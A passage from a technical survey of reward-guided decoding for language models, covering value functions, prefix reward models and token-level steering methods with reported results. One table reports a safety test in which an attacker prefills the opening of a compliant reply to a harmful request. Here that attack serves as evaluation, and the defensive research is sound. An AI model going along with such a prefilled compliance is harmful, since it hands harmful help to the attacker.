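This is the value function, which Zhao and colleagues call the optimal twist. For a finished answer, it equals the answer's potential, and for an empty prefix, it equals the normalising sum $Z_\beta(x)$. In the example, the first opening has a value of 1, the potential of A. After the second opening, the base model writes B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their potentials are 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, so the second opening has a value of about 9.3.

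Averaging over whole completions gives the same result as averaging over the next token first and over the rest afterwards. The value of a prefix is therefore the average value of its one-token extensions under the base model:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V(x, y_{\le t}, v)$$

For the empty prefix, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9.3 gives 5.15, the same normalising sum as before.

A sampler that knew $V$ could draw from the tilted distribution exactly, one token at a time, using

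$$p_\beta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{V(x, y_{\le t})}{V(x, y_{<t})}$$

The second opening gets probability 0.5 × 9.3 / 5.15, or 0.90, as required. Whole answers also get the correct probabilities. When we multiply these probabilities along an answer, every intermediate value cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is $p(y \mid x)\,\phi(x,y) / Z_\beta(x)$, the tilted distribution.

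If the potential is either 0 or 1, the value is the probability that the base model's finished answer will pass. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), for example, defines it as the probability that the completed reply will be safe. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing the exact value function is typically also intractable, so practical systems approximate it.

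### Using the reward model as it is

The simplest approximation is to score the prefix with an ordinary reward model. ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov and colleagues, does this without extra training, but it calls the reward model once for every candidate token at every step.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers may assign any value to a prefix, so its scores for unfinished text need not be meaningful. The proof splits an answer's score into one contribution per token. Training determines only the total, which leaves more unknowns than equations. One solution gives the last token the whole reward and every earlier token zero. A model like that could rank finished answers perfectly, but a sampler steered by it would choose every token except the last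 as the base model would.

The theorem shows only what the loss permits. A real network might still score unfinished answers sensibly, since it processes prefixes and full answers with the same weights. To test this, Rashid and colleagues cut pairs of summaries short, asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising, and compared their choices with the reward model's. Agreement was 80% on full summaries, but 50%, 43% and 50% at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the length. This is thin evidence, because there were only ten pairs at each length, before removing ties.

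A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained ordinary reward models on seven base models and tested them on a held-out tenth of a dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. Given both answers in full, the reward models picked the preferred one 84% to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each, they picked it 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The first halves did contain useful information, because a model of the same size trained to use it reached 89%.

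ARGS nevertheless raised rewards in Rashid and colleagues' experiments. On summaries of Reddit posts, its average reward was 1.57, compared with −0.11 for ordinary sampling. Part of the gain may come from ARGS always choosing the top-scoring token, while the baseline sampled at random. In a translation test, ARGS lowered the standard quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, although the margins of error were wider than the drop.

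### Training on truncated comparisons

Rashid and colleagues' remedy keeps the comparison data and cuts both answers to the same length $i$. The winner's prefix inherits the win:

$$L_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{w}_{\le i}) - r(x, y^{l}_{\le i})\big)$$

Here $y^w$ is the preferred answer and $y^l$ the rejected one. The first half of a preferred answer may be worse than the first half of the rejected one, but such errors average out over enough data. In the limit, the gap between two prefix scores gives the odds that an answer beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second.

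For the summaries, training an existing reward model for one more pass on prefixes took only about two hours on four GPUs. The average reward rose from 1.57 to 2.36, or to 2.06 when decoding also took the top token every time, as ARGS does. The extra computation during generation depends on the relative size of the two models, because the sampler still scores ten candidates per token. It was 4.3 times the base model's computation when the reward model was a little under half the base model's size, but only 0.47 times when the reward model was about a twentieth of the base model's size.

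The odds describe the answers in the dataset, which is a weakness because the base model may finish the same prefix differently. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later showed how this can go wrong. Suppose the best answer in a dataset shares its opening with two poor ones, and a mediocre answer with a different opening loses to the best one but beats the other two. The best answer's opening has lost two of three comparisons, so training gives it a lower score than the mediocre answer's opening.

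### Learning from sampled completions

A more direct approach is to have the base model finish many prefixes, score the results, and train a network to predict the score from the prefix. FUDGE, published by Yang and Klein in 2021, does this for yes-or-no properties. If $o$ is 1 when the finished text has the property and 0 otherwise, the loss for a predicted probability $\psi$ is

$$-\,o \log \psi(y_{\le t}) - (1-o)\log\big(1 - \psi(y_{\le t})\big)$$

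Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, instead minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the final score. The same prefix can lead to different outcomes on different draws, and under both losses the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of those outcomes. With enough data, a flexible enough network therefore learns the value function of whatever quantity it is trained to predict.

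That quantity matters. As Rashid and colleagues (2025) describe it, Controlled Decoding predicts the average reward and exponentiates afterwards, whereas the exact value function exponentiates first and then averages. In the four-answer example at β = 1, the two orders give different results:

| Score for an opening | First opening | Second opening | Chance of choosing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
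| None (base model) | – | – | 50% |
| Exponential of the average reward | 1.0 | 5.0 | 83% |
| Average potential (exact) | 1.0 | 9.3 | 90% |
| Exponential of the best reward | 1.0 | 54.6 | 98% |

Exponentiating the average never gives more than the exact value, and the shortfall is largest for prefixes whose outcomes vary a lot.

Sampling the completions takes the largest share of training compute. The network is specific to the base model that generated them, so a new base model needs new completions and new training, as Rashid and colleagues noted in 2024. At run time, the usual design uses as much compute as ARGS, with one call for each candidate token.

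A system can also skip the network and sample completions as it generates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) suggests doing this when learned estimates are unreliable. The sampled estimate is right on average for any base model and any reward, but it takes a huge amount of computation. For a 200-token answer, with ten candidates per step and eight completions per candidate averaging 100 tokens each, the base model would write 1.6 million tokens. Scoring whole sentences or reasoning steps instead of single tokens reduces that number.

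Small samples also miss rare, valuable endings. D accounts for more than half of the second opening's value but follows it only one time in ten. A sample of ten completions has a 35% chance of not including D, and when D is missing, the estimate averages 4.3, less than half the true value. Networks trained on sampled completions have the same problem, which gets worse as steering gets stronger.

### The average outcome or the best one

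Scoring a prefix by the average reward of its completions can rank the prefix that leads to the best answer below another. Rashid and colleagues (2025) give an example with two prefixes. The base model completes the first with an answer that has a reward of 6 half the time and −6 the other half, so its average is 0. It always completes the second with an answer that has a reward of 4. The second prefix therefore ranks higher, even though only the first can lead to the answer with a reward of 6.

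They argue that a score for improving the base model should not depend on the base model's own habits, and they propose scoring a prefix by its best possible completion. That gives 6 against 4. Their method, FaRMA, learns these scores by alternating the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers with a second loss that replaces the average in the recursion with a maximum:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[V(x, y_{\le t}) - \max_v V(x, y_{\le t}, v)\Big]^2$$

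With perfect training, no prefix ever scores higher than a prefix of the best answer.

The objection has less force against the exact value function than against the average reward. At β = 1, the exact values are about 202 for the risky prefix and 55 for the safe one, so the sampler also favours the risky one. At β = 3 they are almost tied, and at β = 10 the safe prefix has the higher value. $\beta \log V$ is the highest expected reward obtainable from the prefix after subtracting $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. The exact value therefore accounts for steering later in the answer. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\beta \log V$ approaches the reward of the best completion, and as $\beta$ becomes large, it approaches the average reward.

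The right score for a prefix also depends on what the system does next. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* shows that the expected outcome is the best score when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion. If the system instead draws three completions and keeps the best, the risky prefix beats the safe one, with an expected result of 4.5.

Scoring a prefix by its best possible completion has problems too. Almost any prefix has some excellent continuation, even if it is only an apology followed by a fresh start, so the score may hardly distinguish good prefixes from bad ones. Taking the maximum over tens of thousands of estimated values also tends to select overestimates.

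FaRMA still earned an average reward of 2.05 on 100 summaries, compared with 1.56 for training on truncated comparisons and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding. It took 5 minutes, while the other two took about 30 and the base model alone took 2. FaRMA is fast because of a separate design choice: its network scores every possible next token in a single pass. A network trained on averages could do the same, so these results don't show which kind of value is better.

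### Fitting the recursion

The original recursion, with its average, can also serve as a training target. The network's score for a prefix should match the average of its own scores one token later, and its score for a finished answer should match the true potential. One version, which Zhao and colleagues tested, minimises

$$\Big(\log \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{\le t})\,\psi(y_{\le t}, v) \;-\; \log \psi(y_{\le t})\Big)^2$$

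while holding the first term fixed, so that earlier scores move towards later ones. This doesn't require new completions for every prefix, but information from the final potential has to travel back through the answer one step at a time, and errors in later scores contaminate earlier ones.

Nikulkov combines both kinds of target in a method called TCRM, which adds two penalties to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls the score at each token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. The network architecture and the comparison data stay the same. The table shows how often three kinds of model picked the preferred answer when given full answers and when given only the first halves. The log-ratio model, ImplicitPRM, computes its reward from token probabilities.

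| Base model | Ordinary | Log-ratio | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84% / 48% | 78% / 74% | 84% / 64% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90% / 50% | 83% / 78% | 90% / 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% / 51% | 84% / 80% | 93% / 85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% / 60% | 83% / 78% | 94% / 89% |

TCRM was just as accurate on full answers and much more accurate on half answers, though the gain was smaller with small models. Its scores can also be read token by token. When a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as later numbers were correct.

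These scores are close to a value function for steering, but they predict the average reward rather than the average potential, and they average over continuations in the training data rather than the base model's own. Nikulkov also found that they only approximate the expected final score, though the errors shrink as the prefix grows.

### Learning from samples of the target

Zhao and colleagues' own method, contrastive twist learning, fits the prefix scores $\psi$ to the distribution that steered prefixes should have. At each length $t$, the tilted distribution implies a distribution over prefixes, $\sigma_t$, and the current scores imply another, $\pi_t \propto p(y_{\le t} \mid x)\,\psi(y_{\le t})$. Training minimises the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma_t \,\|\, \pi_t)$ over all lengths. Each update raises the scores of prefixes cut from samples of the tilted distribution and lowers the scores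 of prefixes that are likely under $\pi_t$. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises scores that give almost no probability to prefixes that are likely under $\sigma_t$, which should keep a sampler from discarding those prefixes early.

Samples from the target, which are needed to train the network, are hard to get. Rejection sampling works when good answers aren't too rare. When they are, Zhao and colleagues draw a batch of complete answers and weight them by their true potentials. Once trained, the network scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass.

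They compared four ways of learning the scores by using each to steer small models one token at a time, then estimating the KL divergence of the output from the target (lower is better).

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap in a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| Fitting the recursion | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.4 |
| Classifier (SIXO) | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
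| FUDGE | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |

SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish the target's prefixes from the base model's. It did best on gap-filling, where exact samples of the target were easy to get. FUDGE was furthest from the target on all three tasks. The base models were tiny by current standards and the texts were short, so the ranking may not hold for long answers from large models.

### Rewards made of token probabilities

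GenARM, introduced in 2024, trains a second language model as the reward model, using ordinary comparisons of complete answers. It defines an answer's reward as the sum of that model's token log-probabilities. Because the probabilities of the next token must sum to one, there is only one way to divide the total among the tokens, which removes the ambiguity that Rashid and colleagues' theorem exposed. One pass of the second model scores every possible next token. But this division doesn't depend on how likely the base model is to write each continuation, so in general it doesn't give the base model's value function.

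Using the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's as the score solves the problem of scoring unfinished text. ImplicitPRM, in Nikulkov's table, uses this ratio. It scored half answers almost as accurately as full ones, and on the smallest models it scored half answers more accurately than TCRM did. However, its accuracy on full answers was about 6 to 11 percentage points lower than an ordinary reward model's.

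Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, avoid training altogether. The user states a preference in words, such as a dislike of games in a question about enjoyable ways to study maths. The base model then computes the probability of each token with and without that statement in the prompt. With $c$ for the preference text, the score (leaving out an optional discount for later tokens) is

$$S = \sum_t \Big[(1-\lambda)\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \log p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big]$$

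When $\lambda$ is above 1, the score favors text that the preference makes more likely, and it does so more strongly than the base model's usual response to the preference. A suggestion to turn the exercises into a game becomes less likely once the dislike is in the prompt, so its score falls. At inference time, scoring adds only an extra pass of the base model.

REAR's score works on partial answers, and Zhang and colleagues use it in tree search as well as best-of-n. Their derivation assumes that the base model has already been optimised for a hidden reward, in which case the running total includes a forecast of future reward. Without that assumption, the score only measures how well the text so far fits the stated preference. It can't reward a quality that the base model can't detect.

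### Are process reward models calibrated?

For reasoning tasks with checkable answers, the usual approximation to the value function is a process reward model, which scores each step of an unfinished solution. *FunPRM* (2026) describes the common way to label training data for such a model. The base model completes a partial solution several times, and the label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Math-Shepherd instead marks a step as correct if any completion succeeds.

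Math-Shepherd labels a step by its best completion, so the label depends on how many completions the developer samples. If each completion from a step has a 5% chance of success, the step gets a positive label about a third of the time with eight completions and 92% of the time with fifty. A model trained on such labels shouldn't be expected to output success rates.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success when we read their scores as probabilities. This can go unnoticed because a model can rank prefixes perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose two prefixes have true success rates of 0.81 and 0.09, and the model scores them 0.9 and 0.3. The order is right, but a sampler that multiplies by these scores favours the better prefix by a factor of 3 instead of 9.

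The labels are noisy. If the true success rate is 0.5, the share of successes among eight completions has a standard deviation of 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore trains a model, BetaPRM, to predict a distribution over the success rate, with one output for its centre and another for how tightly it concentrates there. A system can then treat a confident prediction of 0.5 differently from an uncertain one. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) measures overestimation separately by squaring the error only where the prediction exceeds the measured success rate. Overestimates are especially harmful when a search keeps the top-scoring prefixes, because it tends to keep those the model overrates.

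A forecast is also calibrated only for the model that finishes the text. A weak model may almost always fail from a step where a strong one nearly always succeeds. For soft objectives such as helpfulness, there are no right answers to count, so developers can check the forecast only against the reward model's final score. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would carry over any errors in that score.

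### Consistent scores

Approximate scores can still be the exact values for a slightly different reward. Scores $\hat V$ are consistent if they satisfy the recursion at every prefix, so each score equals the average of the scores one token later. The final scores $\hat V(x,y)$ then define a potential, and the earlier scores are its exact values.

To see why this matters, take a sampler that multiplies each token's probability by $\hat V$ and rescales. The probability that it writes a whole answer is

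$$p(y \mid x)\prod_t \frac{\hat V(x, y_{\le t})}{N(x, y_{<t})}, \qquad N(x, y_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\hat V(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

If the scores are consistent, $N(x, y_{<t})$ equals $\hat V(x, y_{<t})$ and everything in the product cancels except the final score and a constant. If they aren't, each step leaves a factor that doesn't cancel, so the product also depends on the intermediate prefixes, as it does with masking and low temperature.

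Rohatgi and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Suppose every score is within a factor $\kappa$ of the true value. If the scores are consistent, the total variation distance between the output and the target (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is at most $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$, plus a small sampling error. Without consistency, their bound is multiplied by the number of tokens. For scores within 1% of the truth, the first bound is 0.14 at any length. The second is 28 for a 200-token answer, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 1.

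For scores to be useful, the final ones must be close to the intended potential. Consistency isn't enough, because giving every prefix a score of 1 satisfies the recursion but leaves the base model unchanged.

Scores built from the ratio of a trained model's probabilities to the base model's are consistent by construction. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier evidence that such scores guide individual tokens better than separately trained value networks. But steering with them reproduces the trained model's distribution, so someone has to train a good model first. The consistency also holds only at the original strength, and squaring the ratios to steer harder breaks it.

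Training on truncated comparisons does not guarantee consistent scores across prefix lengths. Rashid et al. (2024) prove that the resulting scores correspond to a different target distribution at each length. Regression on completed answers gives scores that approach consistency only as they approach the true values. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, note that fitting the recursion directly controls the one-step mismatch, while the kind of regression used in FUDGE and Controlled Decoding controls the distance to the final outcome.

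## Reweighting one token at a time

The most direct way to use a prefix score is to apply it when choosing each token. The sampler raises the probabilities of candidates that score well, draws one, and never revises it. This can take far less computation than rejection sampling on complete answers, but small errors in the score can build up over a long answer.

### The basic loop

Most methods of this kind use the same loop, which Rashid and colleagues write out as an algorithm:

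1. Run the base model on the prompt and the prefix, and keep the $k$ most probable next tokens.
2. Append each candidate to the prefix and score the result.
3. Multiply each score by a weight $w$ and add it to the candidate's log-probability.
4. Turn the sums back into probabilities, draw one token and append it to the prefix.
5. Repeat until the answer ends.

If $s$ is the score and $C_t$ the set of $k$ candidates, step 4 draws from

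$$q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{w\, s(x,\, y_{<t},\, v)}}{\sum_{u \in C_t} p(u \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{w\, s(x,\, y_{<t},\, u)}}$$

With $w = 2$, if two candidates are equally probable before reweighting and one scores 0.5 higher, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The weight corresponds to the steering strength $1/\beta$, but many papers call the weight itself β, so in those papers a large β means strong steering. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the same rule as the general form and notes that methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score.

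Masking is the special case in which forbidden tokens score minus infinity and all others score 0. If $e^{ws}$ equals the exact value function and $k$ covers the whole vocabulary, the loop samples exactly from the tilted distribution.

In a toy example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model picks every token uniformly from a, b and c, and an answer passes if it contains no c. Rejection sampling on complete 100-token answers would need $(3/2)^{100}$ drafts on average, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$. A sampler with exact values can reject one token at a time instead, which takes about 150 token draws in total.

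### From PPLM to ARGS

PPLM, an early method introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), changes the base model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. A small classifier estimates the probability that the text has the desired attribute. Before each token, PPLM shifts the stored activations for the prefix several times in the direction that raises this probability. These shifts alone soon produce unrealistic text that the classifier wrongly scores highly, so PPLM also moves the activations back towards text that is likely under the base model.

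Human judges found that 11% of ordinary GPT-2 passages were on a requested topic, against 47% with PPLM. Generating several unsteered passages and keeping the one a classifier scored highest reached only 16%. For positive or negative sentiment, this selection method reached 42% and steering 40%, while combining them reached 74%. Dathathri and colleagues explain that ordinary text often has the right sentiment by chance, so a set of unsteered passages usually includes a good one. Steering during generation helps most when the base model rarely produces text with the desired attribute.

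Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) also tried reweighting the output probabilities directly. This put 36% of passages on topic, compared with 48% for the full version of PPLM, and the paper concluded that shifting activations was more effective.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) returned to reweighting output probabilities, but its classifier estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute, while earlier methods estimated whether the text so far already had it. One test was to complete a rhyming couplet with a ten-syllable iambic line that ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for PPLM. The automatic checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's lines. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables the sampler could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth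 syllable.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding*, or RAD (Deng and Raffel, 2023), replaced the classifier's probability with a reward between 0 and 1 and an adjustable weight. Scoring also took less computation because RAD's small reward model reads only from left to right, so it can store its work on the prefix and process just one new token per candidate. Deng and Raffel tested RAD on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings, by sampling 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening and recording the highest toxicity score. RAD had the lowest average of these scores among the methods they compared, including several that retrained the model, although stronger steering made the text less fluent.

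*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applied the loop to an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences, steering a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model towards helpful and harmless replies of up to 128 tokens. The average reward was about 20% higher than with always taking the most probable token, and GPT-4 judged the steered replies better or equally good 64% of the time. The GPT-4 comparison is stronger evidence, because the average reward came from the same model that did the steering.

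Raising the weight in ARGS increased the average reward only up to a point, after which it fell. An exact sampler could not behave like this, because under the tilted distribution with strength $w$,

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Var}(r) \ge 0$$

so stronger steering never lowers the average score. The fall must therefore come from the prefix scores or from choosing tokens one at a time. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole reply.

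Rashid and colleagues compared token-level steering with best-of-n, using ten answers per prompt. The table shows average rewards, with higher numbers better.

| Task | Unsteered | ARGS | Scorer trained on prefixes | Best of 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| General instructions | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

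Token-level steering was competitive on summaries but clearly worse on the other two tasks. On those two, GPT-4 also preferred the best-of-10 answer more often, choosing it in about half of the comparisons and the token-level answer in about a third.

### Newer results on toxicity

RAD remains a common baseline for reducing toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) found RAD the strongest of the alternatives it tested, but less effective when the prompt was toxic, possibly because harmful context misleads the reward model. IF-GUIDE changes how the language model is trained, and combining it with RAD reduced toxicity more than either did alone.

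*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) runs RAD on newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and plots its results for weights of 50, 75 and 100. These weights are very strong. Even at 50, a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another has its odds multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148, so the reward scores can easily outweigh the base model's probabilities. The paper's own method adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt, rather than the token probabilities, until the completion is no longer toxic. At low temperature, it usually balanced toxicity and fluency better than the baselines.

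Another approach improves the forecast. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li et al., 2025) pairs the base model with a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of text that can sum over all possible continuations exactly. When the hidden Markov model is used alone, its predictions depend too little on the prefix. They are almost the same after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" is a much more likely next word in the first case. The method therefore uses the base model's internal state to set the starting point of the forecast.

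Average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015, and decoding took 14% longer. The sum can be computed exactly only if the attribute classifier has a simple enough form, such as a product of one contribution per token. An ordinary neural reward model doesn't have this form.

### Following the reward model's gradient

The basic loop scores every candidate separately. Using gradients, one forward and one backward pass through the reward model give a rough estimate of how the score would change if any token in the vocabulary were placed at any position in a draft. The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the current text, so it is most accurate for small changes, and replacing one word with another can be a large change.

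*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) uses gradients to tune a set of biases, numbers added to the base model's token scores at each position. It generates a complete draft, adjusts the biases to improve the draft's score, and generates a new one, repeating until a draft is good enough or the attempts run out. Biases on early tokens get more weight because they affect the rest of the text. BOLT was about seven times faster than the competing gradient-based methods, and human judges usually found its text the most fluent.

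BOLT's results also show the risk of optimising against a learned score. The classifier that guided it labelled 96% of its outputs as having the intended sentiment, while a separate classifier labelled 80% that way and human judges 57%. For Mix&Match, a rival method, the figures were 96%, 85% and 34%.

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, use the gradient to estimate the value function. For each of the top $k$ tokens, their method, SConE, has a small auxiliary model fill in a cheap continuation $s$. A learned verifier $\phi$ then scores the completed text, and its gradient extends that score to similar continuations:

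$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(y)] \approx \phi(s) + \nabla \phi(s) \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{emb}(y)] - \mathrm{emb}(s)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}$ is the average of the vectors that represent a text's tokens. The verifier scores only complete text, which avoids the problem with using ordinary reward models on prefixes. But the estimate depends on one simulated ending and a linear approximation.

In a test of SConE, Llama 3.2 1B wrote ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each prompt. Without steering, at least one continuation was toxic for 37% of prompts, compared with 2.75% with best-of-n and 0.25% with SConE. When the test steered towards toxicity instead, which the base model seldom produces after harmless openings, SConE reached 94% and best-of-n 63%. The same classifier steered the text and graded it, so these figures may overstate the effect.

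### Intervening only where the base model is unsure

Many tokens need no steering. After "the United States of", for instance, the base model is nearly certain of the next word. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, intervene only where the entropy of the next-token distribution is high:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

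The GGRO method builds on *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025), which uses gradients to bias every position. When the entropy passes a threshold, GGRO inserts the token that the reward model's gradient ranks highest, then lets the base model continue to the next uncertain point. It generates a few candidate segments this way and keeps the one with the highest reward.

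Lin and Zhang tested two pairs of base and reward models. Both models had 8 billion parameters in one pair and 3 billion in the other. In the safety test, an attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model has to recover. MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice exam.

| Method | Successful attacks, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 8B | Successful attacks, 3B | MMLU-Pro, 3B |
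|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0% | 44.1% | 67.8% | 39.5% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% | 64.8% | 37.3% |
| Best of 64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 65.9% | 44.2% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 54.0% | 59.4% | 44.6% |

When Lin and Zhang replaced the gradient-chosen tokens with samples from the 8B base model, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%, but MMLU-Pro accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%. So most of the gain on MMLU-Pro came from trying several segments and keeping the best. The gradient mattered more under attack, where the base model's own candidates were often bad.

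On a subset of 100 harmful prompts, the default threshold led GGRO to insert about one token in ten. Intervening more often hardly helped, but cutting the share to 6% raised the attack success rate from 26% to 38%. Unlike the basic loop, GGRO always takes the gradient's top choice and the best-scoring segment, so it searches for high rewards rather than targeting a fixed tilted distribution.

### How small errors add up

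Rohatgi and colleagues use the a, b and c example to show how a slightly wrong score can distort the mix of long answers. Tokens a and b are equally good, so a perfect sampler picks each half the time. If the scorer overestimates the value of every prefix that ends in a by 10%, the sampler picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524 instead of 0.500. Every answer still passes, but the mix of answers is wrong, and the error grows with answer length.

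| Length in tokens | Expected number of a's, correct | Expected number of a's, biased | Typical random variation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

In a single 100-token answer, two or three extra a's are lost in the random variation. In 10,000 tokens, the excess is nearly five times the typical variation, and the biased sampler's answers hardly overlap with the correct ones. The excess grows in proportion to the length $H$, while random variation grows only with $\sqrt{H}$. For a relative error $\varepsilon$, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at least of order

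$$\min\big(\varepsilon \sqrt{H},\, 1\big)$$

Keeping the distance small therefore requires a scorer whose errors shrink as answers get longer.

These scores aren't consistent, so the excess from one step doesn't cancel at the next, and the errors accumulate. Backtracking samplers can correct this excess by deleting tokens.

When steering is strong, a small mistake in the reward can cause a 10% error. At RAD's weight of 50, a mistake of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough. A reward model that scores a certain phrase slightly too high could therefore fill a long answer with that phrase, even though no single choice looks wrong.

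A real scorer's errors might partly cancel instead of all going in the same direction, so the example doesn't predict how fast a particular system will drift. But Rohatgi and colleagues saw the same pattern with trained scorers. On the a, b and c task, the loop's output was further from the target than a backtracking sampler's, and the gap widened with length. When a small language model wrote test cases for Python code, the loop also did worse at matching the correct spread of lengths, but no worse at matching the mix of data types.

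### A score that arrives one token late

The other example has no random error. Each token is 0 or 1, the base model picks either with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. Rohatgi and colleagues set the steering strength so that the tilted distribution picks 1 about 73% of the time. They give the sampler the exact value function, delayed by one token, so that each candidate gets the score of the prefix before it.

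Both candidates now have the same score, so the sampler picks each half the time, as the base model would. At the next step, the score reflects whether the last token was good, but both candidates follow that token and have the same score, so rescaling cancels it out. The delayed score therefore gives no guidance, even though it is always within a factor of two of the true value.

Something similar can happen in prose when a scorer can't detect a problem until a few more words have been generated. A false claim may look fine until the wrong date appears, and by then the earlier words are fixed. Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens would help in such cases, because each sentence would be scored after the problem was visible but before the sentence was added to the output.

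### When the loop is still a good choice

The loop suits short outputs. Much of the evidence for it comes from toxicity tests with continuations of 20 to 25 tokens, where the 10% bias in the example above would produce a distance of less than 0.1. Those tests show that the method works at that length, but they are too short to reveal much about errors that build up over a page.

Reweighting one token at a time also works best for qualities that show up within a few words. An insult is usually recognisable within a word or two, early enough for the score to help prevent it. Ahmed and colleagues give "he's got some attitude!" as an example of a snarky tone that doesn't belong to any particular word. Helpfulness and factual accuracy may depend on the whole answer.

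The scorer should use little compute, because it runs at every step. Deng and Raffel calculated that their small reward model added only about 3% to the compute needed to run a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but more than tripled it for the much smaller GPT-2 Large. Tokenization can also limit the choice of scorer. To run ARGS, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) had to choose reward models that split text into the same tokens as the base model, and it used fewer prompts to tune ARGS because decoding was so slow.

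For long answers, the safest choice is a consistent value function, because its errors don't build up with length.

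## Generating whole answers and choosing among them

A sampler can avoid scoring prefixes by letting the base model finish its answers and then scoring them with the reward model, which was trained to score complete text. This wastes generation because most of the finished answers are discarded.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws $n$ complete answers to the same prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't need the base model's token probabilities, and the drafts can run in parallel. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write down its exact output distribution. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh draft scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

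$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

because $y$ wins exactly when no draft beats it and at least one draft is $y$ itself. The table applies this to the four-answer example, where the rewards of A to D are 0, 1, 2 and 4.

| n | A | B | C | D | KL formula | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
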